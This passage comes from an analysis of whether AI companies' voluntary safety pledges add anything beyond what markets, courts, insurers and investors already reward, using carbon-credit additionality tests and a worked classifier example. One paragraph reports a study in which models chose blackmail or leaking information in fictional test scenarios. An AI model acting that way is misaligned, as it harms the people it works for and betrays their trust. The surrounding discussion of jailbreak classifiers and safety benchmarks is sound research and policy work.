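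Neither paper tests its assumption against data. An assessor could check whether application companies adjusted their own testing to compensate when a new version of the underlying model was more or less safe than the last. If they did, Tsoy's model fits better. If they did not, a credible pledge by these companies to meet a low standard might lead the underlying model's developer to put less effort into safety, in which case the pledge would do harm. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer points out that the economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

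In the same paper's model, safety doubles if a regulator requires the provider to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1. With an equal split, each firm's profit also rises by a third, from about 0.19 to 0.25. The firms would not reach these levels on their own, because once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn more by adding less than it had promised. A binding joint commitment can therefore be additional even if everyone who signs it profits, so the signatories' gains alone don't show that a pledge is empty.

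### What competition does to the baseline

In Tsoy's model, competition mostly pushes client firms towards more safety. Askell and colleagues feared it would push the companies that develop the models towards less, because careful testing takes time and the first company to release a new kind of system may win most of the market. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs.

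Adding a second, identical firm to the one-firm illustration shows how this lowers the baseline. Suppose sH = 400 for each firm, and each million that a firm spends on safety beyond its rival's spending delays its release, which loses it 3 million in business to the rival. An extra million of safety now costs a firm 4 million instead of 1 million, so each spends √(400/4) − 1 = 9 million instead of 19 million. Neither gets ahead, because both have cut by the same amount.

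Each firm's total cost, counting its safety spending and its share of the expected harm, is now 49. If both spent 19 on safety, each firm's total cost would be only 39. But if one spent 19 and the other went back to 9, the careful firm's cost would rise to 69 and the other's would fall to 19. A joint pledge to spend 19 would therefore raise each firm's safety spending by 10 and leave both better off, yet either could gain by breaking it. Economists call this a collective action problem. An assessor who ignored the race would set the baseline at 19 and wrongly conclude that the pledge added nothing.

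Askell and colleagues did not claim that this has to happen. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the first entrant because they can learn from its mistakes, and without a first-mover advantage there is little reason to rush. Drug companies also gain from speed but have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and markets make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. This is consistent with the illustration, in which a firm that bore the full harm of 10,000 would still spend 49 under the same pressure.

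Some experimental evidence suggests that a firm's position in the race matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Companies may not behave like people playing a simplified game, but if they do, a firm that has fallen behind would buy less safety unprompted than the leader. The same pledge would then add more safety at the firm that is behind, but that firm would also be more tempted to break it.

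Two other models deal with the catastrophic risks that Tsoy leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their AI's lead over safety research is below a certain threshold, and both race if it is above. In this model, a promise to pause might add nothing below the threshold, because the firms would pause anyway. Above it, the promise would add a lot, but the firms would have a strong reason to break it.

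*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed.

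Gan's comparison of policies is more useful for judging pledges. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule that slows every lab. A single company's promise to go slower could therefore go entirely beyond what commercial motives would produce and still achieve little. The White House accord of September 2026 does not limit its signatories' speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. More safety work also helps, but much less than slowing down. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the share that Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe in the model would still be about 54%.

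## What customers, courts, insurers and investors reward

The economic models depend heavily on the internalised share, which is how much of the harm a firm bears itself. Companies don't publish this share and may not know it. An assessor has to infer it from evidence such as which safety problems companies choose to work on, what lawsuits and insurance cost them, and what they tell prospective investors. This evidence suggests that the share is high for failures that customers notice and can blame on one company, much lower for harm to strangers, and lowest for catastrophes.

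### Safety that improves the product

A company will fix faults that make its model less useful whether or not it has promised to. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined how much such commercial incentives might shape safety research. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, sorted them into nine topics, and added two topics on which the companies had published nothing. For each topic, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its models more useful.

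Four topics accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 31, was the use of human feedback in training. In the best-known technique, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful, so a company that didn't care about safety would still use it. The table gives the ratings for six of the eleven topics.

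| Topic | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive replies | Fewer outputs that the law may ban | Much more helpful models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures | Proof of reliability in fields such as surgery | Sales for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Support for claims that a model is safe | Increasingly required | Some lessons for improving models |
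| Safety by design | 2 | Little public attention | Hard to mandate | Unlikely to help soon |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little gain, and a risk of alarming people | May prompt new rules and negligence claims | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Failures hard to trace to one developer | Hard to write rules for | Valuable as AI agents spread |

Delaney and colleagues expected the last three topics to stay neglected. Safety by design means replacing today's training methods with ones whose safety is easier to prove. Model organisms are simple models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as deceptiveness, to test remedies. Multi-agent safety deals with what happens when AI systems interact.

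The ratings are judgements, and the paper counts miss unpublished research. Robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished because it could help attackers. The counts also partly reflect companies' values. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and Delaney and colleagues suspected that its values explained this better than general commercial incentives did. The study is also more than two years old, and it excluded research on preventing model theft, so it can't be used to assess security hardening. An assessor should ignore the regulation column when estimating the commercial baseline, because work done to satisfy a law belongs to the legal floor.

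Companies gain from showing that they have tested a model, for example by red-teaming it, but they also gain when the model passes. Delaney and colleagues warned that this could make companies' safety evaluations too lenient, and that outside testers who depend on the companies for work may face the same temptation. Commercial motives may therefore produce plenty of testing without making the tests hard to pass.

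### Safety scores that rise with capability

Making a better product also brings some safety improvements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to identify them. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted combination on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low.

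| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| It doesn't tell users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

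About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. A developer can raise its score on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. A pledge to improve such a score would probably add little, because the developer was going to build a more capable model anyway.

The bottom of the table covers cases where commercial progress reduces safety. More capable models contain more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2, but may count as less safe because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 never could. The work needed to counter this is separate from improving the product.

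The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case a high correlation would partly reflect that spending. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection to the method with results from base models, which have not yet gone through the training that turns them into chatbots. Among these models, capability and avoiding misconceptions had a correlation of 0.70. Most deliberate safety training comes after the base-model stage, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

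Ren and colleagues wrote about research, but an assessor could apply their method to a pledge. As an invented example, suppose a company promises to raise a safety score from 60 to 75 with its next model, and other companies' models of similar capability average 72. At most 3 of the promised 15 points go beyond what a more capable model would be expected to achieve. If those companies have made the same pledge, their average is too high to serve as a baseline.

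The correlations also change from one generation of models to the next. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more did better at retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), which businesses pay for. They did worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44), and their knowledge was almost unrelated to their resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). The last two correlations are uncertain, because they changed to −0.16 and 0.34 when the comparison was extended to about 40 models.

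Differences between developers are more informative about the market. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. After Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in rank on these scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks, although each developer contributed only a few models. If customers consistently punished this kind of behaviour, similarly capable models would probably behave more alike. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that training aimed at safety made AI agents considerably less vulnerable than general improvement would predict.

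### Customers and reputation

A failure damages a company's reputation when people can see it and know whose fault it was. Delaney and colleagues cite the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat, when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. A business whose chatbot behaves like that can switch to another supplier. If a model helps a stranger plan a cyberattack, customers will react only if someone traces the attack to that model, and perhaps not even then, since their own service still works.

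Anthropic described these risks in the IPO prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warned that a severe incident could damage customers' trust and bring liability and regulatory costs, and that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its relationships with customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also lists damaged trust among business customers as a way misbehaving models could hurt investors, and calls safety central to the company's brand. A company that sells itself as careful has more to lose from a visible failure, so its commercial baseline is probably higher than a less careful rival's.

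A prospectus is limited evidence, because companies list risks in it partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for not disclosing those risks. The warnings describe ways in which harm could affect Anthropic itself, but not how large the effect is likely to be.

Caution can also drive customers away. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is fighting the designation in court, and warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the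 case ends. Some buyers may delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts, while others may trust Anthropic more for having refused. An assessor therefore needs to know which customers a firm depends on before counting reputation as a reason for restraint.

Price limits how much a company can earn from a reputation for caution. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, who called the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" and thought some open models were just as good. The same article reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to the payments company Ramp. That is consistent with businesses rewarding safety, but it could equally reflect better performance at work such as coding.

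Share prices could give a direct estimate of the internalised share of the harm from some incidents. Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $500 billion and its shares normally move with the market. On the day news of an incident breaks, they fall 3% while the market falls 1%. The extra 2%, or $10 billion, is roughly what investors expect the incident to cost the company in lost customers, lawsuits and new rules. If the total harm was $40 billion, the company bears about a quarter of it. For a developer inside a company as large as Google, the effect would often be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. The method also can't measure the cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

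### What courts can make a developer pay

A victim who sues a developer for negligence generally has to show that it owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused harm that it could have foreseen. (Courts may look at industry custom when deciding what is reasonable, which links liability to the common-practice test.)

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that AI agents make foresight and causation much harder to prove. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners can't sue the agents, because software isn't a legal person. The user gave only a general and lawful instruction, and the developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The owners are harmed, but possibly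 nobody has to compensate them. Mukherjee and Chang see similar gaps in negligence and product liability.

One proposal is for courts to judge the people who shaped the software, treating its safety architecture as evidence of how much care they took. If courts did this, safeguards would become a better legal defence and developers would have more reason to build them. An assessor shouldn't include that added incentive in a baseline until courts have adopted the approach.

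Liability can even discourage safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that if a company has shown how its product could be unsafe, it may be more likely to lose a negligence case when the product later fails. This is one reason they expected little research on model organisms. The same worry could discourage red-teaming, particularly for faults that a company doubts it can fix. But a company that never tests may also look negligent. It's unclear which effect is stronger, so an assessor can't assume that a greater threat of lawsuits raises the baseline for every kind of testing.

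Legal costs can still be large. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover, as well as uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. When a developer gives its customers such a promise, it bears almost all of the losses covered. Copyright owners can usually prove what they own, and often who copied it, but victims of a cyberattack would find it much harder to prove that a particular model had written the malicious code.

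The company's wealth matters too, because even a rich firm is judgment-proof against a large enough claim. As a rough guide, the average legal cost of an accident to a firm is

q × min(H, A)

where q is the chance that the victims win full compensation, H is the harm and A is what the firm can pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion. With an invented q of 30%, an accident that did $1 billion of harm would cost the company $300 million on average, or 30% of the harm. An accident that did $10 trillion of harm would cost it at most about $39 billion on average, or 0.4%.

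These figures are crude. Bankruptcy would also cost the owners all the company's future profits, so A is larger than the company's cash. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and those suppliers would compete with victims for the money. A developer this rich can pay for an ordinary accident, so the internalised share depends mainly on whether victims can prove their case. In a catastrophe, the limit on what the developer can pay would matter more, and even survivors who proved their case would collect very little.

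### Insurers

Insurance could encourage safety by charging developers for risk before an accident happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer covers a developer against a $2 billion accident and estimates a 1% chance of one each year. A premium that just covers the expected loss is $20 million a year. If red-teaming costs $5 million a year and halves the risk, the premium should fall to $10 million, saving the developer $5 million a year after the cost of testing.

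This works only if the insurer can tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. If it can't, the premium stays at $20 million and the developer gets no discount for the $5 million it spent. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned that insurers may lack both the expertise and the capacity to cover a severe incident. Insurers without expertise are unlikely to reward the right precautions, even for accidents small enough to insure.

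Insurance doesn't necessarily give a developer more reason to prevent losses it could pay itself. A developer without cover would already save $10 million a year in expected losses by testing. If an insurer excludes AI accidents from its policies, the developer still bears their cost and so still has a reason to prevent them. Insurance helps most when the insurer knows more about the risk than the developer does, or when the developer would otherwise ignore the risk. It can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents if the premium doesn't rise when the developer becomes more careless.

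A developer that cares only about money has little reason to insure against losses larger than its assets, because most of the benefit would go to the victims. The standard remedy is compulsory insurance, which requires insurers that are willing and able to provide the cover. In the passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be beyond the capacity of any single insurer, or even the entire industry. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

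Sellers also reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders against lawsuits over how they ran it. Insurers evidently charge more for some AI companies' risks, but this cover mostly concerns disputes with shareholders and regulators. For each pledge, an assessor should ask to see the policy that covers the relevant harm, including its exclusions, upper limit and any discounts for safety measures. If no policy gives a discount for the promised measure, insurance shouldn't count towards the baseline.

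### Investors

Investors want a company to avoid harm that would reduce the value of their shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, for the public. This focus is expected in a document written for shareholders, and it helps an assessor identify which harms the company has a financial reason to prevent. Preventing a harm belongs at least partly in the commercial baseline if the prospectus links that harm to a cost for the company, such as a lost contract or a fine, but probably doesn't if the company never connects the harm to its own finances.

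This rule fits catastrophes badly. Nolan reports that Anthropic did tell investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but their shares would be a tiny part of what was lost. They could sensibly accept a slightly higher risk for much higher profit, even though the public would not.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, the company's managers may expect investors to see such spending mainly as a cost. This is weak evidence, because one commentator is inferring motives from the tone of a legal document.

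Anthropic's owners have also limited what ordinary investors can demand. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board, and a company the founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Anthropic can therefore spend more on safety than its investors would like. Any extra safety that this structure would have produced anyway can't be credited to a later pledge, and the same is true of safety that comes from staff acting out of conscience.

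### How much the market leaves out

People who expect the market to produce safety can point to successes. Human-feedback training spread because customers like the results. Developers have reason to protect a trusted brand, and contracts can make them pay for customers' losses. Insurers may also get better at judging AI risks as claims accumulate, as they have in other industries. On this view, many pledges describe what a sensible company would soon do anyway.

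The opposing argument is that AI safety involves a market failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people whose likenesses others use in intimate images. These people aren't party to any sale, so they can't take their business elsewhere or negotiate for better safeguards, and the company and its customer can both be satisfied with a transaction that harms them. Competition doesn't protect them unless a court, an insurer or public anger makes the company bear the cost.

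The two arguments mostly concern different harms, so an assessor can accept much of both. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence in this section, meant as starting points for an investment test.

| Harm | What makes the developer pay | Likely internalised share |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's chatbot gives wrong or offensive answers | Cancelled contracts, indemnities, bad publicity | High |
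| A developer copies protected work | Lawsuits by identifiable owners | Medium to high |
| A user makes intimate images of a stranger | Bad publicity, and lawsuits if the victim can trace the model | Low to medium |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a company that isn't a customer | Lawsuits, if anyone can prove the model's part | Low |
| A model helps to cause a catastrophe | Loss of the company itself | Very low |

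Disagreement is mainly about the middle rows of the table, where the answer could change. Better methods of tracing an attack to a particular model, or court decisions that treat weak safeguards as negligence, would raise the internalised share without any new pledge. A baseline for protection against cyber misuse may therefore need revising within a year or two. The bottom row is less likely to change, because the company's assets set the limit there.

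## The investment test: does the measure pay for itself without the pledge?

If a safety measure earns or saves a firm more than it costs, and no cheaper option would serve the firm as well, the firm would probably have adopted it without a pledge. The investment test checks this for one measure at one firm. The steps below adapt the rules of the CDM and of its successor, a carbon market under the Paris Agreement. The successor's rules for this test, UNFCCC's *Investment analysis*, took effect on 30 October 2025. These rules were written for projects such as landfills and power plants, so the AI costs and benefits in steps 3 and 4 are new.

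1. Write down what the firm would want from the measure if nobody had asked for a pledge, such as fewer lawsuits or more business customers.
2. List the lawful options that would meet that need at least partly. Include doing nothing more, a cheaper safeguard, and the promised measure adopted a year or two later.
3. For each option, add up the private costs: staff, computing, answers that the model gives slowly or refuses to give, sales lost as a result, and any delay to the release.
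4. Add up the private benefits: fewer faults to repair, lower expected damages, and customers won. Leave out whatever the firm gains from signing the pledge, and any harm to strangers that it would never have to pay for.
5. Subtract the costs from the benefits. The option with the highest net benefit is the estimate of the commercial baseline.
6. Change the uncertain inputs and see whether the same option still comes out best.

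The list includes later adoption because UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality* requires developers to consider building the same project later without credits. If a firm would have installed a safeguard 18 months later anyway, the pledge deserves credit for only those 18 months of protection.

Some costs don't belong in the calculation. An earlier draft of UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* excludes money the developer spent before deciding to go ahead, because that money is gone whatever the developer decides. It also excludes the cost of obtaining the credits. For a safeguard that an AI firm has already built, the calculation therefore includes only the cost of running and maintaining it. Staff time spent writing reports about the pledge doesn't count either.

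The investment test counts only the benefits that the measure produces. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors about a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even one its own models did not cause. A developer's safeguards do not prevent a rival's accident, so avoiding the losses from such an accident does not count as a benefit of those safeguards.

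### Which of the CDM's methods to use

The CDM's 2012 tool offers three ways to do the comparison, and the 2025 rules keep all three. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to AI.

| Method | When the 2025 rules allow it | AI measure it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cost analysis: show that the project costs money and brings in none | Neither the project nor its alternatives earn or save anything | A check for a danger that no customer, court or insurer makes the firm pay for |
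| Benchmark analysis: compare the project's return with the return that investors require | The only alternative is to carry on as before | A safety feature that the firm sells separately |
| Investment comparison: compare the project with other options | At least one alternative needs an investment | A safeguard that has cheaper substitutes |

Simple cost analysis is the easiest to carry out, but the UNFCCC allows it only for measures that neither earn revenue nor save money. A safeguard that prevents lawsuits saves money even if no customer pays for it. Simple cost analysis therefore fits only safety measures for which the internalised share of the harm is close to zero.

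The investment test also depends on the alternatives to the measure. An early version of the UNFCCC's CDM tool covered only whether the project itself had any income apart from credits. The 2012 version also covered the alternatives, and the 2025 rules illustrate the reason with landfill gas. An operator who could capture the gas and generate electricity from it may do so without any credits, because that option earns money. Similarly, a system that only searches conversations for weapons questions may earn nothing, while a version that also catches credit-card fraud pays for itself. A firm that would have built the fraud version anyway gets part of the weapons screening almost free.

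Benchmark analysis works when an investment has a measurable return. If a developer spends $10 million on a specially secured version of its model for banks and expects to earn 9% a year on that money, but its investors require 12%, the project fails on commercial grounds. Most safety measures have no measurable return, and most have cheaper substitutes, so investment comparison will usually be the right method.

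Under UNFCCC's CDM tool, developers must normally use figures that are standard in the market, so that they can't claim unusually high costs or demand unusually high profits. The exception is for projects that only one company could carry out, such as an upgrade to its own factory. Nearly every AI safety measure falls under this exception, because only the developer can put a safeguard inside its own model. The assessor therefore has to rely on the firm's own figures much more than a CDM validator did with a wind farm. If the firm says it never approves projects that earn less than 20%, the assessor should ask to see records of past decisions, since the CDM tool accepts a company's internal benchmark only if the company has used it consistently.

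The 2025 rules also apply only where the decision to go ahead is mainly financial, which excludes public infrastructure such as a mass transit system that a city might build at a loss. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it might not decide mainly on financial grounds either, and it might do more than the test predicts.

### Published figures on cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that a strict early draft of the EU AI Act would cost developers 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, with the lowest share for the largest models. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the final law and no private company had yet trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. The method still shows how much such a figure depends on its assumptions.

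Using San Francisco salaries, the calculation for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations adds five staff for three months (€362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000), for a total of about €0.8 million. It assumes that internal testing takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in training computation. For a model trained with a hundred times more computation, the cost therefore rises to only €1.4 million, while the investment in the model grows from €61 million to €2 billion. The cost falls as a percentage of investment mostly because of the assumption about testing time, so a developer that found dangerous models much harder to test would get a higher percentage.

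The Future Society's estimates leave out work that companies would do regardless of the law, such as training models not to produce harmful speech, so they depend on its own judgement of what counts as additional. It based them on public documents, interviews with experts, and compliance costs in industries such as cars and medical devices. It was also arguing for stricter rules, although it says it chose assumptions that would make the cost look high. The breakdown has no separate line for computing, refused answers or delay, which can cost a developer far more than five salaries.

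*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports measurements for one safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The classifier is a program that reads a conversation with an AI model and stops the answer if it detects something dangerous. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

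A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a much cheaper system. It screens every conversation at almost no cost, using a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate AI model for a closer look. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

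The new system needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous one. If the previous system added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds roughly 3.5% of 23.7%, or 0.8%. This is only an approximation, because the two papers tested different versions of the classifier on different models.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.38% refers to conversations and the 0.05% to queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured both generations on production traffic, the older one refused 0.073%. All of them work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing its safeguards are practical. But the company also had to pay for the computing, so it had good reason to measure that properly.

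### A worked example: a weapons classifier

Suppose a frontier developer has revenue of $30 billion a year and spends $5 billion a year running its models for customers. It pledges to run a classifier on every conversation with its models, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The firm is invented, but its figures are based loosely on Anthropic's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) found that at least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing in 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. If the same share applied to Anthropic, serving customers would cost it at most about $4.8 billion a year.

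The classifier costs it $90 million a year:

- Computing costs $40 million, which is 0.8% of $5 billion.
- Refusals cost $30 million. The classifier refuses 0.05% of queries, and the example assumes that each refusal loses the firm twice that query's share of revenue, because annoyed customers take other business elsewhere.
- Staff and testing cost $20 million, enough for about 40 people.

All the figures for the benefits are invented. Without any extra safeguard, the firm has a 1% chance each year of a weapons incident that someone traces to its model. Lawsuits and lost customers would then cost it $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. The classifier prevents 80% of that loss. It also brings in $20 million of profit from cautious customers.

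The firm has a cheaper option. A small team could review suspicious conversations afterwards and ban the users responsible. This would cost $10 million, prevent 40% of the loss and win half as many customers. In this example, all the options are lawful.

| $ million a year | No extra safeguard | Review and bans | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected losses avoided | 0 | 40 | 80 |
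| Profit from customers won | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Net benefit | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The classifier pays for itself, since it leaves the firm $10 million better off than doing nothing. But review and bans would leave the firm $40 million better off, so they are the commercial baseline. With these numbers the pledge is additional, and it costs the firm $30 million a year to keep. An assessor who compared the classifier only with doing nothing would wrongly conclude that the pledge adds nothing.

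That $30 million also helps check whether the pledge could have changed the firm's decision. For projects that use benchmark analysis, the UNFCCC requires credible evidence that income from credits enables the project to go ahead. For a pledge, the equivalent is evidence that goodwill, lighter regulation or a rival's matching promise is worth at least $30 million a year to the firm. If these benefits are worth much less and the firm runs the classifier anyway, either the firm has other motives or one of the estimates is wrong.

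The next table shows the result of changing one input at a time. If the result is negative, the firm would prefer review and bans, so the pledge adds something, whereas a positive result means the firm would have chosen the classifier anyway.

| Input | Central value | Changed to | Classifier's net benefit minus that of review and bans ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | −30 |
| Yearly chance of an incident | 1% | 0.2% | −62 |
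| Yearly chance of an incident | 1% | 3% | +50 |
| Firm's own loss from an incident | $10 billion | $25 billion | +30 |
| Share of the loss that review and bans prevent | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| Extra computing | 0.8% | 0.4% | −10 |
| Extra computing | 0.8% | 23.7% | −1,175 |
| Queries refused | 0.05% | 0.38% | −228 |
| Profit from customers the classifier wins | $20 million | $70 million | +20 |

The answer depends mostly on two unknowns, the chance of an incident and what it would cost the firm. The firm would prefer the classifier if the yearly chance of an incident were above 1.75%. No assessor can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance of something that has never happened, so the test is inconclusive for a cheap modern classifier.

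The test would have been much more decisive for the classifier of early 2025. With 23.7% extra computing and 0.38% refusals, that classifier would cost the same invented firm about $1.4 billion a year. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, which would give the invented firm $3.3 billion a year. The old classifier would take more than two-fifths of that, and would make commercial sense only if the firm expected at least a 35% chance of an incident every year. A pledge to run it on all traffic would clearly have been additional, but the same pledge may add nothing once the technology is cheap. The assessor should therefore use the firm's costs at the time of its decision, and repeat the test when those costs change.

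This classifier's result is inconclusive, so it would fail under the CDM's rule that the answer must hold across a realistic range of assumptions. The combined tool is even stricter. If varying the assumptions doesn't give a conclusive answer, UNFCCC takes the remaining alternative with the lowest emissions as the baseline. For AI, an assessor would assume that the firm would have chosen the safest remaining option without the pledge, which here is the classifier itself, and would give the pledge no credit.

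That rule makes sense when someone is about to sell credits and a mistake would raise emissions, but it loses information when the purpose is only to judge a pledge. Ecometrica proposed measuring degrees of additionality by how much the credits improve a project's return, and rejecting projects below a threshold such as two percentage points unless other evidence supported them. When someone suggested replacing pass or fail with a graded scale in the 2025 rules, the expert panel declined because the standards it worked under did not provide for one. An assessor of AI pledges is free to report that the classifier's contribution lies somewhere between nothing and the full difference between the two safeguards.

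The choice of ranges can also decide the result. PCResearch, commenting on a draft of the 2025 rules, asked for numbers to define a "reasonable" variation in each input. The panel responded by adding a default approach based on the CDM's. No defaults exist for AI, so the assessor should write down the range for each input before calculating anything. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the ranges to get a preferred result.

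### Why cost alone proves little

A firm decides whether to adopt a safety measure by comparing its cost with what the firm gets back. Low cost alone, though often cited, is therefore very little evidence of whether the firm would have adopted the measure without the pledge. The Future Society used its cost percentages for a different purpose, to argue that strict rules would not hold back innovation, and that is a reasonable use for them.

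Suppose a developer that invests $2 billion in a model is considering two measures that each cost $1 million, or 0.05% of the investment. One makes the model's answers more reliable and brings in $3 million, so the firm will adopt it anyway. The other makes it harder for a stranger to use the model to design a pathogen. It prevents $50 million in expected harm to the public but saves the firm only $100,000. The firm could easily afford this second measure but would skip it without a pledge, because it improves no manager's results. A pledge to adopt it would be both additional and easy to keep, since the firm needs only $900,000 of goodwill to break even. Voluntary pledges may be best used for cheap, neglected measures like this one.

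*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, makes the opposite argument, that a high cost is evidence of sincerity. Anyone can promise to be careful, so outsiders learn more from a costly signal, which is a statement or action whose sender loses something by not following through. The sender may make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, spend money at the start, or take on payments that continue for years. It may also take on an early expense that it can recover later, depending on how it behaves.

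For example, suppose a firm gains $40 million if the public believes it is serious about safety. A sincere firm also values a certain safeguard at $50 million for its own sake, while an insincere firm places no value on the safeguard itself. If the safeguard costs $20 million, both firms buy it and the public can't tell which is sincere. If it costs $60 million, only the sincere firm buys it, because the insincere firm would spend $60 million to gain $40 million.

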